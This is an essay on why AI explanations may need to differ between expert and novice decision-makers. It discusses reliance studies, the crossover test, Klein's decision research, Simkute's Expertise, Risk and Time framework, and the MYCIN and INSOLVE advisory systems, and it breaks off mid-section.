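# Fitting AI explanations to the decision-maker: why one style does not suit every user

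## What it means for an explanation to suit a user

An AI system that advises a person can also explain why it produced that advice, or why the advice may be right. Researchers in explainable AI have many techniques for producing such explanations. Real users differ a good deal, but most of the technical work assumes a generic user, as Dhar, Brandl and colleagues observe in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025).

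A system that examines photographs of moles might give two doctors the same recommendation, to biopsy a particular mole, but explain it differently to each. Both have the same decision to make. A dermatologist who looks at moles all day receives the photograph with part of the mole's edge tinted red, and needs a second or two to compare that with what she had already noticed. A family doctor who sees a worrying mole perhaps once a month receives a short paragraph saying that the edge is irregular, the mole has two colours, the patient says it has grown, and these signs together usually justify a biopsy.

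Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, argue that the two doctors may well need those different explanations. They say the best explanation depends on the work, meaning how people in that job actually reach decisions (what they look at, in what order, and under how much time pressure and risk). It also depends on the user, meaning what this particular person knows and believes about the system. Few people would dispute this in general, but it is harder to say what a study would have to find to support it, and several findings that look like support are not.

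### Five ways to explain the same advice

An explanation style is the content, form and amount of detail of an explanation. Feature attribution gives each input a weight that shows how much it contributed to the output. For the mole, the diameter might count strongly towards a biopsy, the patient's age a little less, and the lack of any family history slightly against. When the input is an image, the weights usually appear as a heat map, which colours the regions that counted most. A system can also show similar past cases, such as four earlier moles with their biopsy results, and let the doctor judge how similar they are. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result, for example that the system would have recommended waiting if the mole had had a smooth edge. Written reasoning explains in sentences how the evidence leads to the advice. Language models can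 now write this on demand, with citations, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues warn in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) that an answer may not reflect the sources it cites.

These styles require the reader to reason in different ways. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (2019), Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that a list of attributions leaves the user to pick out the cause from many factors, whereas a counterfactual presents fewer factors and indicates what would have to change for the outcome to differ. Explanations that present similar cases require the user to reason by analogy.

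Explanations can also vary within a style. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. One compared the applicant with somebody who got the loan, another with the applicant's own earlier circumstances, and another with a hypothetical version of the applicant. Some gave only the minimal causes and some gave all of them. Lay readers did not favour the contrasting versions overall, and their ratings varied with the situation and the reader. Ratings like these, from people reading about a decision a system has already made, tell us more about which explanations people like than about which ones help them decide.

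### Expert in what?

Domain expertise is skill in the work, gained by training and long practice. AI expertise is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail. A person can easily have one without the other. Dhar and colleagues propose a scheme in which doctors and bankers rank high on domain knowledge and low on technical knowledge, developers rank the other way round, and patients and bank customers rank low on both.

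Task expertise, or skill at a particular decision, is narrower than domain expertise. A dermatologist who has spent ten years treating eczema has domain expertise but little practice with moles. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reviews evidence that experts process familiar material faster and more accurately than novices but lose this advantage in unfamiliar domains. A study that groups people by job title may therefore group them wrongly. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) makes finer distinctions. It separates formal, applied and personal knowledge, and a person may have any of these about machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the setting in which they encounter the system.

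Different gaps in knowledge also seem to cause different problems. According to work summarised in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people new to AI benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where the task was to judge whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately, experienced tutors occasionally rejected correct AI suggestions.

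A user's beliefs about the system make up their mental model, an inner picture of how it works that they use to predict what it will do. Suppose the family doctor thinks the system uses only the photograph, when it also uses the patient's age. A biopsy recommendation for a harmless-looking mole on an eighty-year-old will then look like a mistake. A weighted list with age near the top would correct this belief, but a heat map could not, because age is not in the photograph.

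### What studies measure

The obvious outcome to measure is decision accuracy, which is how often the person decides correctly with the AI's help. But a user who agrees with everything will score well whenever the system is good, so researchers also count over-reliance, which is following AI advice when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite error, rejecting advice that is right, is called under-reliance.

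To count both, researchers can look only at cases where the user and the system initially disagree. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see a language model's answer with its citations, then answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, the physician switched 64.3% of the time. When the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. That second rate varied greatly with how physicians judged the citations. Those who thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The groups were small and based on the physicians' own ratings rather than random assignment, but the gap is very large, and it can't be seen in the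 rise in average accuracy.

Researchers test understanding by asking questions about the explanation, or by having people predict the system's output, which tests their mental model directly. They also measure how long decisions take. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations caused large swings in decision time. They also increased reliance on the AI, at least as much when its predictions were wrong as when they were right, and average accuracy did not improve. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour they can observe. Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that people may have to rely on a system they distrust.

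### Liking an explanation and deciding well with it

Trust and satisfaction are easy to measure with questionnaires, but they can be poor guides to how well an explanation helps people decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat on a plate of food exceeded a given share, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the plates, the explanation showed four similar plates, and for the other half it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient list and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% of the time with the similar plates.

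The same research is a reason not to rely too heavily on tests of mental models. When a separate group only had to predict the AI's answer, accuracy was 64% with either style, and most people preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, which they may not bother to do when making their own decisions.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) also found a mismatch between the explanations people liked and those that helped them. Chae, Lee and colleagues had 179 people judge four loan cases before and after seeing an explanation. People rated if-then rules highest, but their decisions did not detectably improve after seeing them. They rated counterfactuals lowest, yet made an average of 0.31 more correct decisions out of four with them. The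 ranking of styles is uncertain because the tests compared each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other groups, and people who saw weighted factors also improved somewhat. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the best-liked style was the most useful.

Part of the reason may be that satisfaction measures something else. Users in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, although they performed quite differently with the two. Their satisfaction tracked how well they had done. Hospital staff in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. Even a rise in acceptance would have been inconclusive,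 and *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) explicitly does not treat one as evidence of a better decision.

Different people say they want different explanations. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that the same explanation could hinder an expert and give a trainee too little, and one healthcare worker sketched a separate design for each. This is a good reason to build and test both designs, but the interviews don't show whether trainees would make better decisions with theirs.

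### The crossover test

Education researchers have had a similar argument about learning styles. Many teachers believed that "visual learners" should get pictures and "verbal learners" should get words. *Learning Styles* (2008), by Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, describes the evidence this theory would need. Learners certainly have stable preferences, but these don't count as evidence. Researchers would have to sort learners into groups, randomly assign the people within each group to one of at least two teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results would support the theory only if the method that worked best for one group differed from the method that worked best for another.

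That pattern is a crossover, and the same test works for AI advice with little change. Users replace learners, explanation styles replace teaching methods, and a common set of decisions replaces the final test. Suppose researchers run the test on family doctors and dermatologists, showing everyone the same moles and the same AI advice. Both tables below show the percentage of correct decisions, using invented figures.

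| Invented figures, no crossover | Advice only | With heat map | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | 60 | 66 | 76 |
| Dermatologists | 80 | 82 | 85 |

Written reasoning adds 16 points for the family doctors and 5 for the dermatologists, so the benefit of explanation depends on expertise. Switching from heat map to written reasoning adds 10 points for a family doctor and 3 for a dermatologist. A statistical test for interaction, which checks whether the gap between two styles differs across groups, might well come out positive. Yet both groups do better with written reasoning, so the right policy is to give it to everyone, and identifying the reader first would not improve anyone's decisions.

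| Invented figures, crossover | Advice only | With heat map | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | 60 | 66 | 76 |
| Dermatologists | 80 | 86 | 81 |

Here, switching from heat maps to written reasoning raises the family doctors' score by 10 points and lowers the dermatologists' by 5, so the best style differs between the groups. With equal numbers of each, the average is 78.5% if everyone gets written reasoning, 76% if everyone gets heat maps, and 81% if each doctor gets the style that suits their group. Tailoring therefore adds 2.5 points over the best single style, whereas without the crossover it would add nothing. Only a result of this kind shows that different users need different styles to decide well. The dermatologists' higher scores in every column don't affect this conclusion.

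Pashler and colleagues concede in a footnote that sorting users can still be worthwhile when the groups don't do best with opposite styles, if one group benefits from something that doesn't affect the other. If dermatologists scored the same with and without the written paragraph, leaving it out would save them reading time, but researchers would have to measure that saving.

Real data are noisier than these tables, and each half of a flip needs its own evidence. In *Is it really a neuromyth?* (2024), Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger applied the test to 21 learning-styles experiments. Matching teaching to learning style had a small average benefit, but only 11 of 42 learning measures (26%) had a crossover. They counted a crossover whenever at least two groups did better with matched teaching, however small the difference. With two groups and no real effect, chance alone would produce a crossover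 about a quarter of the time.

Which style is best also depends on which error does more harm, rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more willing to accept correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but people who saw examples were worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Researchers therefore need to decide which error matters more before testing whether the best style differs between users. Comparing occupations is also difficult because a radiologist and an air traffic controller cannot take the same test. Researchers can only see which style works best within each job, and the jobs differ in many ways besides how people decide.

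Differences in expertise seem more likely to produce crossovers than differences in taste. Pashler and colleagues, who are sceptical of learning styles, accept that the best instruction depends on what a student already knows. The evidence on AI advice is thin so far. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of investment decisions, people with less investment expertise moved further towards the AI's advice, but an exploratory analysis found no reliable sign that expertise changed the effect of personalising the advice. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so most of them could not have detected a crossover between novices and experts.

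## The argument from how experts decide

Few studies of AI advice could have detected a crossover between novices and experts, so the main reason to expect one comes from older research on skilled work. Human-factors researchers have spent decades studying how firefighters, nurses and weather forecasters make decisions on the job. Auste Simkute, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Edinburgh, used that research to work out what AI explanations should look like. Simkute published the argument with Luger and colleagues in *Explainability for experts* (2021) and extended it in a thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024).

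The argument starts from the claim that experts mostly decide by recognising what kind of situation they are in from its details, including untidy ones that don't fit. An AI system takes in the details but returns only a conclusion. The expert has little basis for judging it, and so may reject good advice or follow bad advice. A useful explanation would restore the details and let the expert explore them. Novices lack the experience that makes those details meaningful, so an explanation designed for experts could overwhelm them.

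Simkute built this argument from a review of the most cited human-factors papers on expertise, keeping those whose findings seemed transferable to AI. Simkute calls the result an extrapolation. Each step therefore depends on how solid the older finding is and whether it still holds when the advice comes from a modern AI system.

### How fire commanders choose without comparing

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues completed a study of fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. They interviewed 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about unusual incidents that had demanded skill, and examined 156 decisions the commanders had made. The commanders rarely compared the merits of different actions. Usually the first action they thought of was workable, and they took it.

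Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. The expert notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a floor, and matches them to a familiar pattern. Recognising the pattern brings to mind at once what to aim for, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and what people normally do in such a case. If the case is straightforward, the expert simply does that.

If there is some doubt, the expert tests the action by mental simulation, which means imagining it being carried out. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's training firm ShadowBox Training, the expert goes ahead if the imagined outcome is good, and otherwise adjusts the action, takes another look at the situation, or moves on to the next action that comes to mind.

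In Fire Engineering's *Fireground Command Decisions*, a commander orders a crew to take a 45 mm hose into a burning building. As the crew does so, the commander pictures the attack, realizes the hose would make little difference to so large a fire, and orders a 65 mm hose instead. The commander never compares the advantages of the two hoses, and thinks of the larger one only because the smaller one failed in the imagined attack.

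Kahneman and Klein (2009) cite Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. But in *Sources of Power*, Klein notes that people often can't describe what they noticed, or how they judged a situation to be typical. An AI designer who asks experts which cues matter may therefore get an incomplete list. The list may also depend on who gives it. In the late 1980s, researchers tested expert meteorologists who had worked together for years and found that they disagreed in their judgements of the main cues for microbursts, which are sudden, violent downdraughts.

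### Starting with a view and testing it

Fire commanders can often see what is going on and need to decide what to do about it. In other jobs, working out what is going on is most of the task. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) sets out the data/frame theory of how people do this. According to the theory, people always start interpreting events from some viewpoint, or frame, however minimal. The frame affects which data they look for, and the data may lead them to change the frame.

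Suppose a forecaster looks at the radar at the start of her shift and decides that a line of storms is dying out. That is her frame, and it leads her to check whether rainfall is easing and the wind is dropping. Then a weather station reports a strong gust. She might keep the frame and suspect a faulty instrument. She might elaborate it, deciding that the line is dying except for one active storm at its southern end. Or she might replace it with a new frame in which the storms are strengthening, and look for other signs of that.

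Simkute reads this research as showing that people do best when they commit to a frame early but provisionally, and keep testing it. An AI system that outputs "storms strengthening, 80%" has already framed the situation for the forecaster. She didn't choose the frame, doesn't know which observations led to it, and can't easily tell which ones would count against it. Klein and colleagues, in work that Simkute cites, warned that "spoon-feeding" interpretations to experts could frustrate and demotivate them. More seriously, experts who skip building a frame may also lose the habit of questioning it.

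### The forecasters and the nurses

Simkute relies on two examples from real jobs. In one, expert weather forecasters refused to use a computer system's metrics because the metrics were "too smooth", showing the main trends in the data without the noise. According to Simkute, experts need that noise to see which cues are important and which are doubtful.

This story comes from a 2007 paper by Stuart and colleagues. Neil Stuart of the US National Weather Service moderated a session on the psychology of expert forecasters at the American Meteorological Society's 2005 *Forum on the Future Role of the Human in the Forecast Process*, and the story probably came out of that kind of professional discussion, not an experiment. Simkute doesn't say how many forecasters there were or compare their accuracy with and without the smooth metrics. The story is decent evidence of what forecasters will accept,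 but it doesn't show that noise helps them forecast.

Other meteorological sources complicate Simkute's argument. *Comparison of deterministic forecasts generated by computer models and manual methods*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, reports that modellers try to represent every scale of atmospheric motion, predictable or not. Human forecasters disregard and damp down the unpredictable features, because this makes their forecasts more accurate and less jumpy. So forecasters do a good deal of smoothing themselves. This is compatible with Simkute's argument if they object to a machine smoothing for them out of sight, rather than to smoothing itself, but it means that noise has no value in itself.

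It may also be hard to settle the matter by scoring forecasts. The US National Severe Storms Laboratory points out in *Precipitation forecast evaluations* that most traditional measures give a smooth rainfall forecast a better score than a detailed one with the details in the wrong places, even if the smooth forecast is very badly aligned with the rain. A person looking at the two maps may judge them differently. So an expert who rejects smooth output could be ignoring a real gain in accuracy, or could be right that the score misses something.

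The other example concerns critical-care nurses. According to Simkute, experienced nurses who relied on their own expertise were better at spotting unusual cases and picking up information that could prevent critical illness. Novices who followed a checklist could diagnose a problem but not anticipate one. The experienced nurses also considered fewer options, whereas the novices had to produce several and compare them.

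The original study, *From beginner to expert* (1992) by Patricia Benner and colleagues, covered 105 nurses in the intensive-care units of eight hospitals. The researchers asked groups of nurses to tell stories from their practice, and observed and interviewed some of them at greater length. They concluded that nurses at different levels of skill live in different "clinical worlds", meaning that they notice different things and feel called on to respond differently. They also found that a nurse's sense of responsibility for what happens to the patient changes with skill.

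This supports the idea that experts and beginners notice different cues at the same bedside, but it is much weaker evidence that intuition beats a checklist. Stories and observation can't establish how many deteriorating patients each group would have caught, and the researchers did not randomly assign nurses to use a checklist or not. The experienced nurses may have done better simply because they knew more, in which case they might have done better still with a checklist.

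### What an explanation would have to provide

Simkute derives several requirements for explanations for experts from these findings. An explanation should show the cues behind the output, along with noise and unusual interactions that did not help the system's prediction. Many explanations leave out the noise and interactions. A list of the three factors with the greatest weight, for example, omits others that might have helped an expert see that the case was strange. A heat map over a photograph of a mole at least leaves the rest of the picture in view, so the dermatologist can still notice something the system overlooked.

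Experts also need to search freely. Simkute reports that they decide what to look for next based on what they have just found, and that their analysis suffers when a system restricts them to fixed categories. An interface could let them open any data point, compare cases they choose, or change an input and watch the output change. Changing inputs produces counterfactual explanations on request, and it fits the mental simulation in Klein's model because the expert can test "what if" questions on the screen.

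According to the data/frame theory, experts should also be able to form a first view and then test it. Oddly, the design goals in Simkute's thesis do not include withholding the AI's answer until the expert has formed an opinion, although that would be the most direct way to meet this requirement. It would not fully protect experts from the AI's mistakes, since the physicians in the dermatology experiment answered alone first and still gave up many correct answers when the model was wrong.

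### Where experts need restraint

An explanation that only gave experts what they wanted would leave them prone to some well-known errors. Long experience can produce what psychologists call the illusion of validity, an unjustified confidence in one's own judgement that stops a person considering other possibilities. Simkute cites research in which experts missed errors in automation because they failed to challenge their intuition. Removing context can also make these problems worse, by pushing experts towards whichever option stands out most or towards rejecting an output that does not match their usual way of working, as some air traffic controllers have done.

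Simkute therefore recommends that designers slow experts down when a mistake would have serious consequences. A system might require an extra click to reach the explanation, or ask the expert to confirm having read it. Checklists and rule-based protocols can also help. Under stress, an expert facing an unfamiliar situation has to invent possible solutions, hold them in memory and imagine the consequences of each. A checklist reduces some of that work and can remind the expert of similar cases and what resolved them.

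A checklist may play a different part here than in the story about the nurses, which would explain why the people with the checklist did worse there. A beginner who has only a checklist will miss whatever is not on it, while an expert who has already recognised a pattern can use the checklist to test that first impression. This is an interpretation, and the nursing study did not test it.

Information that would otherwise help people can harm them when they are in a hurry. People under time pressure tend to consider one option at a time and accept the first that seems adequate, so a long list of alternatives is mostly wasted. They are also prone to overutilisation, which means using every available resource without noticing that they no longer have the attention to do it well. Experts under time pressure perform better with less information and fewer options, according to research that Simkute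 cites. They also tend to prefer acting wrongly to waiting too long, partly because acting gives them a feeling of control.

So an expert needs access to a lot of information but should not have to see it all at once. Simkute's usual solution is to keep the screen sparse and let the expert expand any item, for instance by hovering over it. This is sensible, but it assumes that a hurried expert will know which item to open. If the clue to a problem is behind an ordinary-looking item, a sparse screen could have the same fault as the smooth forecast.

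### The Expertise, Risk and Time framework

Simkute and colleagues combine these ideas in the Expertise, Risk and Time (ERT) framework. Designers rate the user's situation as high or low on each dimension, which places it in one of eight segments, and then look up what kind of explanation to provide.

Expertise here means previous experience of making the decisions without an algorithm's help. Risk is the harm an error could cause. A designer judges it by considering how many people the decision affects, how serious and lasting the consequences are, whether anybody could reverse them, and whether they would reach beyond the organisation. Simkute wants the level of risk settled early in the design process because individual perceptions of risk are unreliable, and even experts of comparable standing can perceive the same situation differently. Time pressure is the harm a delay could cause,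 or the time available to finish the task.

The table below condenses Simkute's advice for the eight segments.

| User and level of risk | Plenty of time | Little time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, high risk | Signal the risk; show patterns, noise and alternatives; allow free search and changes to inputs; slow the decision down | As with plenty of time, but show one item at a time, highlight critical points, hide detail until requested and offer a checklist |
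| Expert, low risk | Show patterns in context; allow free exploration; fit explanations into normal work without interruptions | As with plenty of time, but show less on the screen and one item at a time |
| Novice, high risk | Signal the risk; offer a checklist; describe each factor in detail and make options easy to compare | Signal the risk; offer a checklist; guide the user through critical points; use simple bar charts; match the length to the time available |
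| Novice, low risk | Describe each factor in detail; let the user question the output and give feedback, in order to learn | Put factors in order of importance; guide the user through them; allow questions and feedback |

The most striking difference is that experts get tools to explore freely, while novices are guided along a path. Simkute warns that an interface designed for experts could lead novices into errors and keep them from developing expertise, while one that ignores how experts work could prevent them from using skills that took years to acquire. This predicts a crossover, in the sense used in the previous section, with each group doing better on the interface designed for it.

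Experts who face high risk with little time are the hardest segment to design for. Under the framework, designers should help these users recognise critical information quickly but also slow them down, and show the noise in the data but also reduce clutter. These goals aren't strictly contradictory, because a system could speed up the reading and then insert a pause before the final decision. But the pause would use time these experts have little of, and the framework gives no rule for how long it should be.

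### Three journalists and two designers

To show how a designer might use the framework, Simkute worked with Bronwyn Jones, an experienced journalist and a co-author of the 2021 paper, on fictional newsroom scenes. In the most detailed one, a designer called Leila is planning explanations for a system that suggests photographs for news stories. She watches a journalist called Ada try out a prototype that doesn't yet explain anything.

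Ada has a few minutes to publish the day's top story, about a meeting at a G7 summit in Cornwall between Boris Johnson, Joe Biden and Cyril Ramaphosa, the president of South Africa. Millions of people will see it. The system picks out keywords as she types and offers five photographs. Ada isn't sure what Ramaphosa looks like, so she chooses the highest-rated picture, which seems to show the right three men. She wishes she knew why the system rated it so highly and how certain its identification of the third man was. She asks a colleague and searches online for pictures of Ramaphosa. The third man turns out not to be Ramaphosa, so she replaces the photograph.

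Leila rates the situation as high in risk and time pressure. She notes that Ada knows a lot about journalism but little about this topic, and then chooses from the goals for experts. She ends up with six goals: present information one piece at a time, reduce clutter, convey the risk, help Ada recognise patterns, make critical information quick to find, and slow the decision down. Her design lets Ada step through single pieces of information and expand them with the cursor, highlights the important factors in context, and displays the level of risk.

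Leila's goals include slowing Ada down, but none of the features she chooses does this, which suggests how hard that goal is to meet along with the others. In the story, Ada was saved because she paused to ask a colleague and search for other pictures.

The more basic difficulty is that Ada's job gives her expertise in the domain, but not in the task that went wrong. She can judge a news photograph in an instant, but she can't recognise a face she has never learned, and highlighting patterns does little for someone who has no stored pattern to match them with. She needed something much simpler, either a labelled photograph of Ramaphosa next to the suggested one or a warning that the system was unsure of the third face.

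Leila also watches Marc, who is new to the job and is putting together a Cannes Film Festival gallery with no strict deadline. She rates his expertise, the time pressure and the risk as low. She chooses detailed descriptions of the factors, colours showing how much each contributed, and a way to question the system. The next day a colleague sends Marc a blog post accusing his organisation of erasing black and minority ethnic winners at Cannes, and he realises that the system had recommended only white celebrities.

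So the risk was not low, even in a story written to illustrate the framework. It is also unclear whether Leila's design would have helped. Even a detailed explanation of why the system chose one photograph would not show that it had ignored a whole group of people. To see that, Marc would have needed information about the full set of recommendations, such as a comparison between the people pictured and the list of winners.

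The third journalist, Salim, is investigating a politician's business dealings. His tool maps connections between people and companies, with links to the source documents. The map seems to tie the politician to more than 20 offshore companies. Salim has plenty of time, but a false accusation could lead to a libel suit. His designer, Jo, lets him manipulate the data and open any point for more information, and puts the explanation behind an extra step so that he has to engage with it. Salim already treats the connections as tip-offs to check himself, and says he could hardly blame the AI in court.

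A specialist in newsroom technology and several experienced BBC journalists checked that the scenes were plausible. This makes the scenes useful for illustrating how designers might apply the framework, but they can't show whether its advice works because the people in them are invented.

### How well the argument holds up

Much of the evidence predates machine learning. Klein's fire commanders had no computer to advise them, and much of the research on automation comes from the 1980s and 1990s. This matters because a machine-learning system may rely on statistical patterns that no human expert uses. In that case, showing experts the original data helps them form a separate judgement but doesn't reveal why the system produced its output. A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious in the whole scan still doesn't know whether the system found something real or reacted to a flaw in the image.

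Simkute does cite newer studies in which experts made similar complaints about AI systems. In one, medical experts resisted an AI system because its static output didn't show the complete picture of a patient. They preferred to see which factors had influenced the prediction most, so that they could tell which ones they might be able to change. Experts therefore still have the old complaints, even though the technology has changed. But the medical experts were asking for something close to a weighted list, the tidy kind of explanation that the forecasters' story counts against. These studies also report what experts want, which can be a poor guide to what helps them decide.

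Two levels of expertise are too few. Simkute defends the choice by citing Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's research on how people acquire skills, which suggests that people only begin to use very different strategies once they become experts, so finer distinctions below that point matter less. But when Benner and colleagues applied the Dreyfus model to nursing, they distinguished four levels, from advanced beginner to expert, and found that nurses at each level noticed different things. Simkute's definition of an expert also includes extensive practice with feedback. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the hose was big enough, but people in some jobs rarely find out whether they were right. They may have long experience without much skill at recognition, yet the framework would place them with the experts.

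The framework also leaves out AI expertise, since Simkute assumes that domain experts are new to AI and understand little about it. That may have been reasonable in 2021, but the same thesis describes a growing gap between newer professionals, who know a lot about AI, and older ones, who know more about the work but less about computing. Two equally skilled journalists could need different explanations if only one knew that face recognition performs badly on some kinds of photograph. That journalist might need only to see which faces were involved, while the other would first need to learn about the weakness.

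Another difficulty is that many people who receive AI advice have to justify their decisions. Ada must be able to tell her editor why she chose a photograph, and Salim may have to defend his story in court. Experts recognise situations quickly and often can't say how, but Simkute notes that they are unlikely to decide this way when they have to justify the decision. An explanation that draws an expert's eye to the right cue can improve a decision without giving a reason that another person could check.

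Requiring reasons may make some decisions worse. *Sources of Power* cites an experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which people did worse at some decision tasks when they had to analyse the reasons for their preferences. Designers might therefore do better to give experts an explanation that supports recognition while they are deciding, and keep a separate record of sources and factors for anyone who later asks why. The framework has no dimension for whether a user must justify the decision, so it doesn't prompt designers to consider this separation.

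Simkute acknowledges other limits. A design team needs time to work out its users' expertise, risk and time pressure in advance, and a user's situation may change from hour to hour. Copying how humans decide could also carry human biases into decisions made with AI.

The work that introduced the framework did not test whether it leads to better decisions. Simkute ran four online workshops with 32 interface designers at the BBC and seven postgraduate design students. The participants read a scenario and suggested features that would meet the goals for experts in high-risk situations. Their ideas included highlighting outliers, showing past cases in which the system had been wrong, and a page of sliders for exploring how different factors affect the output. Most of them thought that two of the goals, uncovering patterns and supporting mental simulation, were too similar to separate, so Simkute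 merged them. The workshops helped make the framework more usable for designers, but no journalist used the resulting designs to choose a photograph.

Researchers could run the crossover test on experienced and new picture editors, using suggested photographs, some of them wrong. One style would be an open display that lets editors explore all the underlying detail, and the other would be a short guided explanation. If Simkute is right, experienced editors should choose better with the open display, and new editors with the guided explanation.

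## The same help for novices and experts: medical rules, insolvency advice and a game partner

Simkute's framework predicts that experts and novices will make better decisions with different explanations. People who built advisory programs encountered this possibility long before modern machine learning. One such program was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them.

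MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, which the team wrote with the help of specialists. The program found the rules that could identify the organism making a patient ill and checked their conditions one by one, asking the doctor for any missing facts. A doctor who wondered why a question mattered could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's result, and so on.

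The rules seemed suitable for teaching because they came from experts and the program could already display its reasoning. William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, built GUIDON, a program that used the rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

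### What one rule left out

One of MYCIN's rules dealt with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Put simply, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient takes corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The numbers reflect both how strong the evidence is and how important it is to consider that organism when choosing a treatment.

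A student who typed WHY would see this rule and learn that steroid use suggests these three bacteria, but not why. Steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body, including these three, cause an infection. MYCIN's knowledge base didn't include this explanation, or even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The rule also contained an unstated strategy. MYCIN checked the conditions in the order the rule's author had written them, so it established that the infection was meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial. Going from the broad diagnosis to the narrower one is sensible, but the program could not explain the choice because nobody had recorded it.

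MYCIN tried rules in the order people had added them, which had no medical basis. The program might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. A student who imitated its questions would learn some of a specialist's method along with some arbitrary ordering, and couldn't tell the two apart.

### Reasons that experts no longer need

An even simpler rule, that doctors should not give the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, had puzzled Clancey soon after he joined the project. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls knowing what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Someone who knows this can see that the rule protects a child's appearance, and might ask whether it should still apply when the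 infection is life-threatening and no other drug will work.

Many doctors could not supply such reasons either when the team asked them to justify rules they believed and followed. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they consciously took. Clancey concluded that experts had dropped these steps because the steps hardly change from one patient to the next. A doctor doesn't need to think about bone chemistry each time she treats a child. This fits Klein's account of experts who recognise a situation without being able to say how.

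A student needs the reasons behind a rule, if only to remember it and to make sense of new rules. But working out every case from the causes of disease would be slow. Experienced doctors tend to go back to causes when a finding is very odd, or to check a diagnosis they have already reached.

Deciding how much of the reason to give is also hard. Anyone who asks why tetracycline discolours teeth can keep asking until the answer involves the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that the right stopping point depends on the explanation's purpose and on what the reader already knows, because an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something familiar. Sometimes this means giving less detail. One MYCIN rule listed five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid, each with its own set of numbers for viral, bacterial, fungal and tubercular infection. An expert simplified this to say that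 a low value suggests a virus and a high one suggests one of the other three. A still more general idea was that infection in the membranes around the brain and spinal cord stimulates protein production.

Clancey wrote a demonstration program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by connecting each rule to a familiar story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The explanation for a rule about alcoholism, for example, was that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and also weakens the patient's defences.

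Clancey's careful analysis of what explanations contained gives good reason to expect students and doctors to need different ones. The crossover test can't be applied to it, because Clancey did not compare the decisions of students and doctors who had seen the same explanations. In 1993, he still thought the analysis was sound but would have taught differently. He would have had students use the original MYCIN, then go to the clinic to find cases it failed on and explain why. That exercise would have taught them when to distrust the program, which knowing the reasons behind its rules might not do.

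### What insolvency practitioners chose to read

A later experiment gave novices and experts the same system. Insolvency practitioners deal with companies in financial trouble and have to decide, for example, whether a company should keep trading or close. In *A validated expert system for decision making in corporate recovery*, Collier, Leech and Clark (1999) describe INSOLVE, a program they built to model how specialists make such decisions. They checked it with 17 experts and found it accurate.

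INSOLVE became the basis of a long research programme. In 2006, as part of that programme, Vicky Arnold, Clark, Collier, Leech and Steve Sutton published an experiment in which 146 insolvency professionals used a fully working advisory system on a complex case. The experts were 64 partners and managers, and the novices were 82 more junior staff rather than students.

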